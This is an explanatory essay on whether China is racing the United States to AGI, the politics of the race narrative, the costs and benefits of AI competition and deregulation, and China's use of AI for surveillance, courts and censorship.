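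He and the researcher Kristy Loke gave their reasons in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The government mainly wanted firms to adopt AI so that the economy could rely less on cheap exports.

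In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote another paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Drawing on it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Lu points out that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which spread to many countries. The government has also not pooled the country's compute, a step Lu considers necessary for any serious state attempt at AGI.

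Spending is weaker evidence of whether China is racing. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese companies may spend less only because they lack chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Lu that it would make no sense for them to bet everything on scale. If shortages are holding them back, they could spend more once those shortages ease.

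The failure to pool compute is harder to explain this way. A government determined to reach AGI with few chips would have even more reason to move them from weaker developers to the best one, and Beijing has the power to do this. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which makes sense if it is building a domestic chip industry over ten years, but not if it expects the next three years to decide the race.

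Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that either country is racing to AGI, partly because neither has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models, which would make little sense if the models were weapons meant to dominate the world. Open models can still be part of a competitive strategy. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges China to use them, along with low prices, to gain commercial and geopolitical influence. His subtitle, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", refers to Mao's strategy of winning rural areas before attacking the cities.

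### Evidence that it is, or soon could be

Chinese leaders have paid attention to AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to its development. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Lu thinks this wording is cautious and notes that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". But governments do not usually put a technology in a national plan unless they think it is possible.

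The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Chinese executives, like American ones, have investors to impress, so their speeches are weak evidence of what the government wants, though their companies can race without orders from the state.

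State money is also available. Amadori and colleagues point to a Bank of China plan worth 1 trillion yuan, and in 2024 the government set up a 344 billion yuan fund for the chip industry. Amadori and colleagues also cite official warnings to Chinese AI leaders about travelling abroad, a small step towards secrecy. One result of China's push for self-sufficiency is Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, which UTS (2025) described as a home-grown alternative to American hardware. Any country cut off from the best foreign chips would want its own, whether for a superintelligence project or for ordinary factories. But the same chips could serve either purpose, so China is building some of what a race would need.

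Williams (2025) argues that Xi Jinping is mobilising the Party, cities and companies to outpace the United States in AI, but that this may not work if America and its allies cut off foreign technology. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel compares the urgency of the contest to that of the nuclear arms race and the space race. Both are persuasive that the two countries are competing, but even an urgent national effort to lead in AI does not show that China's government will accept a greater risk of losing control of AI to reach superintelligence first.

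China's armed forces plainly want AI. In a 2019 defence white paper, the government said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Better drones and targeting software could threaten Taiwan or American ships even if they fell far short of AGI. An American government might reasonably respond with better air defences, but it would be a mistake to treat Chinese military drones as evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence.

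A government can also hide what it is doing. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A frontier AI programme would be harder to hide because it needs enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, but outsiders who knew about a data centre might still not know what developers were training there.

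A government can change its intentions much faster than it can build data centres. Since about 2020, prominent Chinese scientists have discussed the dangers of advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI and ways to control it, co-written by Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese laboratory. Such scientists may make a reckless programme less likely. But they also take AGI seriously, and if a new American model frightened China's leaders, many experts could explain to them what it meant. If China then decided to race, it would start with models only six to nine months behind American ones.

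On balance, China is competing hard and some of its companies want to build superintelligence, but its government does not appear to be racing for it. The last judgement is the least certain, because it relies partly on a lack of evidence of such a race, and a government might conceal that evidence.

### How the race story spread

Americans began describing AI as a race with China in 2017, in response to the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's ambition was real, but several early promoters of the race story also had a commercial interest in it. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate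 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned early on, in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), that talk of a race could itself raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners, even if nobody was racing yet.

The idea of a race gained influence in Washington after 2021, when a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Officials under President Biden increasingly feared that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it lasting dominance, and they used chip controls to hold China back. President Trump's officials still spoke of a race but meant something different by it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, and David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run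 on American technology. On that view, selling chips to China could help America win, which was also the stated reason Biden's officials had wanted to stop the sales.

The phrase can be used to justify both policies, so it doesn't explain either one. It is also useful to many people. Palantir and Scale AI, which used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays on the race, and it reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story of a race with China a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and companies also use the story to argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues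 see a familiar pattern in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerate a foreign threat.

Other people gain from the view that China is not racing. The Chinese government would like Americans to believe that its aims are peaceful and that chip controls are pointless. Companies that sell to China would like this too, and researchers who favour cooperation have an easier case if China is not racing. Transformer's main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy, and Lu discloses this while criticising the ideas behind that policy. None of these interests shows who is right. OpenAI would want government help whether or not China was racing, so its lobbying is poor evidence either way.

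*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) offers an explanation that depends less on lobbying. It traces China's approach to AI back to Deng Xiaoping, who, after the disasters of Mao's rule, treated science and technology as the driver of agriculture, industry and defence. China's economy then grew roughly a hundredfold in four decades. Chinese leaders with this history may see heavy state support for AI as ordinary development policy, while Americans who expect superintelligence see the same spending as a bid for world power.

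### Could racing create the rival it fears?

If China is not racing, an American government does not need to skip safety tests to beat it, and so cannot defend racing as necessary. The government could still argue that dominance would be good for Americans or for the world, but it would then be arguing for seizing an advantage rather than for self-defence. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding could do more harm than the threat.

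A mistaken belief in a race may also create one. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how this could happen through a security dilemma. American leaders speed up because they think China is racing, China's leaders take this as a sign of hostile intent and speed up too, and American leaders then feel that they were right. China's leaders already have more evidence that the other side is racing than American leaders do. A commission created by Congress has recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, while experts were meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's talk of global dominance made things very hard for people in China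 who were arguing for safety rules.

American pressure could provoke China to race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which the United States tightens its technology controls and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the chip restrictions have been at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it.

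The leader's progress also shows its rivals what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but other developers now knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it. Their conclusion fits ideas that a good research team can reproduce, but it is too strong as a general rule, since machines for making advanced chips have stayed out of China's reach for years.

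There is less evidence that American rhetoric changes Chinese policy. China announced its goal of leading the world in AI before the idea of a race took hold in the United States, and in the nine years since then the Chinese state has not visibly raced to build AGI. Chinese leaders may discount what American politicians say and react much more strongly to what the United States does. If so, chip controls and a crash programme would matter more than rhetoric.

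### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a race before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials soon estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 of these missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States expected to have. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

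President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because American spy planes had not found the missiles, but he could not say so without revealing the secret flights. Satellites then photographed much more of the Soviet Union. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now think there were about four, fewer than the United States had.

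Analysts had estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and assumed that it would build that many. Some of the highest estimates came from the air force, which would receive many of the new American missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it learned that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than estimated. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for this weakness, and the Soviet Union then built so many that it caught up by about 1970. The American build-up helped turn a mostly imaginary race into a real one, though it was not the only cause.

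The AI case differs in some ways from the missile gap. Nobody disputes that Chinese companies have strong models, which outsiders can download and test. It is less certain what China's government plans to do with the technology, and satellite photographs cannot show that. Governments can also underestimate a rival. In September 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had already tested one a few weeks before that estimate. Both mistakes are good reasons to distrust confident claims about a rival, including reassuring ones.

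### What a cautious state should do

A government that cannot know its rival's intentions can still learn from what the rival does, and it is better to watch chips and data centres than speeches. For illustration, suppose officials start with a 50 per cent chance that China is secretly racing. They think its leaders would say little about superintelligence 60 per cent of the time if China were racing, and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing little would lower their estimate only to 40 per cent. Suppose they also think that China would show no visible signs of pooling its compute just 20 per cent of the time if it were racing, and 95 per cent of the time if it were not. Seeing no such signs would lower the estimate from 40 to about 12 per cent.

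*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government building AGI devote significant intelligence resources to measuring China's progress, because Western observers have overestimated it in the past. Analysts could monitor data centres' electricity use, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important companies and researchers. Such monitoring costs far less than a race and makes the government less likely to overestimate or underestimate China's progress.

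Uncertainty does not require a state to assume the worst if it would have time to react. It can afford to wait as long as

time to notice a race + time to respond < time for the rival to overtake

If China needed two years to build enough data centres to overtake, and the United States needed nine months to notice and six to respond, waiting would leave a margin of nine months. If China could overtake within a year by stealing a model or finding a much cheaper method, waiting would be too risky. A cautious American government would therefore protect its models from theft, watch China closely, and keep spare chips and electricity ready for quick use. It could do all this without skipping safety tests or announcing that it meant to dominate the world.

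China's intentions matter most to people who already accept the other premises of the case for racing. They have good reason to prepare in case China starts racing, but not yet to act as if it has.

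## Does competition leave people better off?

A government can have good reasons to compete in AI even if no rival is racing. Better AI could make people healthier and richer, and if rivalry brings it sooner, that might justify competition even without security reasons.

### The case for speed

AI already speeds up some research. In 2022 Google DeepMind, a laboratory in London, published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists had often spent months or years working out a single structure. Knowing a protein's structure helps them look for drugs that act on it. If later systems could do much more of a scientist's work, new treatments and cheaper energy might arrive years earlier.

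Rivalry could help by drawing in money. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited in *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, an August 2026 column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Most of these investors want profits and would probably have invested without a rival state. Governments' fear of falling behind matters more for research that companies have little reason to fund. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States created the research agency ARPA, which later paid for the network that grew into the internet. The same fear led the United States to fund the moon landings, which cost far more and did much less for most people's lives.

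Competition can also make AI cheaper. According to the same column, cheap open models from China have made AI easier for developing countries to use. But prices were already falling fast before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models famous. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri reports that the cost of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that fall therefore probably came from better engineering and competition among American companies.

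### The cost of delay

If AI could save many lives, delaying it would mean more people die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest estimate starts from the 40 years that people alive today have left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as

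(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

These limits come from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. A government deciding whether to race is choosing between getting it sooner and getting it later, so the acceptable risk is far lower. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it arrived, getting it a year sooner would justify at most about 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk. In the example used for the break-even test, racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 15 per cent. If the catastrophe were extinction, those ten points would mean about 830 million expected deaths, and racing would have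 to bring superintelligence more than 13 years sooner to prevent as many.

Bostrom also models the best time to launch if safety research keeps lowering the risk. His formula amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. He sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent and m₁ at about 0.07 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, r is about 0.69, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 3.4 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that would take about two and a half years.

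A death rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average for how many years people have left to live, but it is more than three times the share of people who die each year, because most people alive are far from old. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. With the real death rate, launch should wait until the risk falls to about 1 per cent, which would take a little over four years. A country that is six to nine months ahead cannot wait that long without losing its lead.

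Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards AGI, then in many cases pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. He acknowledges that developers have less room to pause when they are competing closely. His argument therefore supports racing only in part, because a race gets a country to AGI sooner but makes it harder to pause before full deployment.

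He also counts only the interests of people alive today, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. If future generations count too, extinction is a much greater loss than a few years' delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of AI against humanity's other extinction risks. In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's research reduces the danger from AI by more than the chance of extinction from other causes during the year. Binder was surprised to find that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who cared only about their own survival would accept more.

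Adding up years of life can also give answers that almost everyone would find repugnant. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of humanity that dies. In that case, an AI that killed 96 people in every 100 and gave each survivor 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 56. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

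A narrower argument for speed still holds despite these objections. If a faster programme is no more dangerous than a slower one, delay does harm, mostly to the old and the sick. A healthy 20-year-old can wait five years for a safer system, but many people of 85 would die before it arrived.

### Gains from AI and gains from being first

New technology benefits many people besides its developers, so President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", reported in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), is a poor description of who gains. Researchers in any country can use DeepMind's protein structures for free. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, while consumers got most of the rest through better and cheaper products.

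AI companies might keep more than that, especially if only a few can build the best models. When AI replaces workers, some of what employers used to pay in wages will go to the owners of models and chips. The country where those owners live can tax their profits, and it gets well-paid jobs and more say over technical standards. These advantages are worth competing for, as in any large industry, but many are transfers between countries. If a customer in Brazil switches from OpenAI to Moonshot, China gains revenue that the United States loses, and the customer gains only if the new model is better or cheaper.

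People in countries that do not lead may also have to wait for AI's medical benefits. Effective combinations of HIV drugs were available in rich countries in 1996, but by 2003 few of the Africans who needed them were getting them. Cheap generic drugs and foreign aid helped most, and being first would not have solved the problem for everyone. Getting AI's medical benefits to people quickly would require measures similar to those generics and aid.

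### Duplication, electricity and jobs

States competing over AI spend some of their money on things they could have bought from each other, as China does in trying to replace Nvidia's chips. Abiri cites Nvidia's forecast in May 2025 that new American restrictions would cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Duplicating another country's work can be useful, since two countries may try different methods, and a second source of chips would be valuable if a war stopped production in Taiwan. But a chip factory built only because a rival refuses to sell adds much less to the world than one would expect from its price.

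Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and those in the United States and China used about 70 per cent of that. The effects are more noticeable locally, where households may have to help pay for new power lines or live near a new gas plant. Most of this demand would exist without competition between states, but a government that sees data centres as a matter of national survival is less likely to listen to local objections.

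Speed also makes it harder for workers to adjust. In an occupation where people work for 40 years, about 2.5 per cent retire each year. If AI removed a quarter of the jobs over ten years, employers could in principle make the whole reduction by not replacing people who retired. If it removed the same jobs over two years, retirement would cover only a fifth of the cuts, and employers would have to make the rest through redundancies. Leading in AI does not protect a country's workers from this. A call-centre worker in Ohio can lose a job to an American model as easily as one in Manila can, although the United States would have more tax revenue from AI companies to spend on helping its workers.

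### Weaker rules

Some politicians and companies cite the race as a reason not to regulate AI. Abiri calls the policy they want the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government gives up safety rules to win first and plans to deal with the problems later. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. OpenAI and Google had also asked the federal government to override state laws, citing national security or competition.

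Abiri sees a narrower version of the policy in China. Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI, but kept security assessments and strict content rules. In both countries, the argument for weaker rules rests on the assumptions that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to security than weaker rules take away. He thinks all three are false.

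Some of his evidence that leads do not last is weak, because it relies on percentage gaps in Arena scores, which mean little. But he is right that the American lead is short. A government that abolished a safety law to gain a few months might leave the public without the law's protection for years.

Abiri draws on other industries to assess whether rules slow developers down. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which reportedly cut the average time to authorise them by 40 per cent. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. These cases show that good regulation can be much faster than bad regulation, but not that it is as fast as having no review. A review of almost ten months would use up the whole American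 lead in public models.

Regulation has delayed useful things. Patients who needed a new drug in the 1980s could wait more than two years while officials reviewed the application, and those who died waiting were less visible than the victims of a bad drug would have been. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, according to an estimate Abiri cites, and many small banks stopped offering some kinds of loans. In China, a security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months.

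But delay sometimes prevents a disaster. In 1960 an American drug reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Doctors elsewhere prescribed it to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe deformities, while the United States had only a few cases. Reviews can also get faster with practice. Most leading Chinese models after ERNIE Bot passed their assessments within weeks once officials had standardised the paperwork.

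Abiri mainly argues that deregulation harms the security it is meant to serve. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down the stock market. Rules could require AI companies to mark the images their models produce, and make platforms liable if they ignore obvious fakes. He also fears that without compulsory tests, AI companies will release models that help terrorists make biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Adversaries can use an unsafe American model too, especially if they steal it or the company lets anyone download it.

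American rules would not stop a foreign government from making fake pictures with a Chinese model, so he overstates how much security regulation in one country can provide. But some rules work whichever model an attacker uses. If companies that make DNA to order have to check what their customers are buying, they can catch a dangerous order designed with any country's AI, without slowing AI developers down.

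At most, then, the race is a reason to avoid rules that would delay frontier models for months without making them much safer. The ten-year ban would have blocked many state laws on fake images and unfair hiring software, and the race doesn't justify abandoning those laws.

### Countries outside the race

In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 per cent and all other countries 18 per cent. These are Epoch AI estimates cited in the essay, as reported in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Per person, the United States received about 75 times as much as countries other than itself and China. People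 abroad can use American data centres over the internet, which narrows the gap in use but not in control.

Research is similarly concentrated. In 2025, three quarters of the more than 10,000 researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked for American or Chinese employers. Most of the people who decide which languages a model handles well, or which dangers to test for, will therefore never live with the results in Kenya or Bangladesh.

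Dependence matters most when a supplier can cut off access. *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*, a July 2026 opinion article in India's Hindustan Times, cites recent American decisions on who may use Anthropic's advanced models as evidence that a model available one day can be restricted the next. Chinese officials have reportedly also discussed limiting foreign access to some of China's best models, although Xi Jinping warned in July that unequal access to AI could become a "new historical injustice". Poorer countries faced a similar problem in 2021, when India, a main supplier of their Covid-19 vaccines, held back exports to vaccinate its own people.

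Open models offer some protection, because a company cannot take back a model someone has already downloaded. A hospital in Dhaka could keep using a downloaded Chinese model even if relations with China broke down. But the hospital would still need chips to run it, and the developer could refuse to release the next version.

Governments outside the two powers have said fairly consistently that they want access to AI and a part in making the rules. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for AI that serves African development, and for more computing power, skills and data in Africa. In 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa, asked for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access. China also belongs to BRICS and favours the same approach, so the statement partly reflects the position of one of the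 two powers.

The two powers now offer these countries competing partnerships. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. (The column in Prothom Alo puts its membership at 38.) *US vs China AI race enters new phase* in the Financial Express lists Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. The American partnership, Pax Silica, mainly covers chips, minerals, energy and other supplies for AI. India joined Pax Silica in February and did not sign the WAICO agreement, while Kazakhstan belongs to both.

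Neither partnership guarantees its members much influence. WAICO gives developing countries seats, but as the Hindustan Times article points out, its structure is still unclear and having a seat is not the same as having influence. Western-led bodies have a similar problem. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a 46-member AI partnership that other countries can join only if they accept principles that many of them had no part in writing.

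Smaller countries gain something from the rivalry while they can deal with both sides. Indonesia, for example, can ask an American company to match a Chinese price, or ask a Chinese company for better training and support. But in August, Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not belong to both partnerships. If they have to choose, they will lose much of this bargaining power and still face the risks of a race they never agreed to. Cheap technology may also benefit a government more than its people, for example when the government buys it to monitor them.

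## How does China use AI to monitor and control its people?

Probably no government monitors its people with AI on a larger scale than China's. Police use AI to recognise faces, internet companies use it to remove forbidden posts, and prosecutors use it to recommend sentences. Much of this serves social control, which means using monitoring, censorship, propaganda or the threat of punishment to shape what people do, say or organise.

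The Communist Party monitored and controlled people long before it had computers. Under Mao, officials used work units, household registration and secret personal files to learn where people lived and what they thought. These tools weakened after 1979, when the economy opened up and millions of people moved to find work. In about 2000 the police began connecting their databases across the country, in what they called the Golden Shield Project. Citizens now need a national identity card for many everyday services, so one number links much of what the state knows about them. The police collected far more data than officers could read, and they hope AI will solve that problem.

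The government gives several reasons for these systems. It cites terrorism in the north-western region of Xinjiang, where attackers killed dozens of people at a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2014. It also wants to clear court backlogs, make sentences more consistent, manage crime, traffic and rubbish in cities, and keep order online. The Politburo held a study session on governing the internet in November 2025, and according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*, China's leaders now encourage officials to use AI in everything from agriculture to the judiciary. Most governments share some of these aims. But Chinese law defines extremism so broadly that it can cover wearing an "abnormal" beard, and cameras used to find pickpockets can also be used to find protesters.

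### The policing platform in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. By credible estimates, the authorities held up to a million of them in "political education" camps from late 2016. A computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped officials choose whom to investigate. The most detailed account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to report to the platform and receive orders from it. Cure53, a Berlin security company, then reverse-engineered the app.

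The platform gathers data from cameras, some of which recognise faces, from sensors that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones, and from checkpoints that record people's movements. Officials also visit families at home to collect information that these devices can't, such as how someone practises religion. The platform links all this to each person's identity number and looks for behaviour it classes as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, using unusually large amounts of electricity, or leaving one's home district without permission.

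It then sends an officer to question the person or their relatives. The officer may also check the person's phone for any of 51 "suspicious" tools, including WhatsApp. The officer reports back on whether the person needs further investigation, and other officials decide whom to detain. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks.

Much of this required little AI. Most of the rules Human Rights Watch could see were simple instructions, such as to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. It examined the app but not the central computers, so it could not tell whether the platform also used more advanced analysis.

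Chinese government documents leaked later in 2019 show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and put 706 in criminal detention.

Such numbers are hard to reconcile with a precise search for terrorists. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Xinjiang's roughly 25 million people were planning violence, and that a system flagged 90 per cent of them and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 2,250 people correctly and about 250,000 wrongly, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be planning violence. The real platform was probably much less accurate, since it treated avoiding one's front door as a warning sign. These errors might not matter to a government that wanted to frighten a whole population into obedience.

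In December 2019 the regional government said that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Many Uyghurs have since received long prison sentences, and the United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Outsiders know little about how the platform has changed since 2019, because few independent investigators can work in Xinjiang.

### City cameras

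Other Chinese cities have less intrusive versions of the same idea. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes the "City Brain" in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and in 2021 Western media reported that it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. Towns run smaller platforms under it, and in 2023 one of them, Zhangjiang, ordered software from the technology company Baidu to spot street vendors and illegally parked cars, and to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The order did not specify what kind of crowd would justify an alarm.

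Camera networks can help the police act quickly. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. After the protests of late 2022 against China's Covid-19 lockdowns, police tracked down even some protesters who had covered their faces, and warned them at home not to protest again. The police probably used phone data as well as cameras.

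Ryan and colleagues work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that is very critical of the Chinese government, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for their study. They rely largely on Chinese procurement documents, state media and company advertising, whose writers have no obvious reason to make the systems look repressive. But police forces and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate how well their equipment works, and an order for software doesn't prove that anyone uses it.

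### Language models in policing and the courts

Police forces have begun adding language models to these networks. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain was using DeepSeek-R1 to help process data. Police in Weiyuan county, in the north-western province of Gansu, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements. Ryan and colleagues think such uses are at an early stage. A model could help most by combining reports from many sources and suggesting what officers should do next.

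In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told every court to develop an AI system by 2025, but promised that AI would only assist judges. Shanghai's police, prosecutors and courts share the 206 System, a platform built by the speech-recognition company iFlytek and launched in 2019. It checks evidence, advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest, and estimates how dangerous the suspect is to society. Two academics with access to the system found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but did not fully disclose the data or methods behind it.

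Since 2023 Shanghai's prosecutors have also trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents. If the system recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form. The prosecutor still makes the decision, but agreeing with the system takes less work than disagreeing, so prosecutors in a busy office could end up almost always following its recommendations.

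Other countries use AI in court too. Brazilian courts have developed or adopted more than 140 programs, and Malaysia uses software to recommend sentences. AI can improve justice by finding a missing document or showing that a proposed sentence is unusually harsh. Officials in Anhui province say a similar system has cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50 to 70 per cent.

But the Communist Party controls the police, prosecutors and courts, and Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. Defence lawyers have little chance of challenging a faulty recommendation, especially if they cannot see how the system reached it. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI mainly worsens existing problems in Chinese justice rather than creating a new kind of problem. That seems right, and it means the same software could do much less harm in a country with independent judges.

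A prison in Guangzhou has used face recognition to flag prisoners who look angry, so that a psychologist can intervene. Psychologists dispute whether anyone can reliably read emotions from faces, and an error could affect how guards treat a prisoner who has done nothing wrong.

### Censorship and opinion monitoring

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies do most of the censorship themselves. Ryan and colleagues describe a process in which software compares each post with lists of banned words, and AI models examine text, pictures, sound and video. The software blocks clear violations within seconds and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, whose decisions then help train the models. A platform can also leave a post online but show it to very few people, which is harder for the author to notice than a deletion.

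The big companies sell censorship technology to smaller ones. Baidu offers a version that customers can run on their own computers, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a system that can check workplace group chats. Commercial competition therefore makes censorship cheaper, even though companies are not allowed to opt out of it.

Censors still need human reviewers, because jokes and coded phrases change faster than the software can learn them. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 Chinese job advertisements from 2025 for these reviewers. Most offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and employers wanted "political acumen" as well as basic computer skills. Reviewers have to guess what will become sensitive next, because the party's instructions may be out of date.

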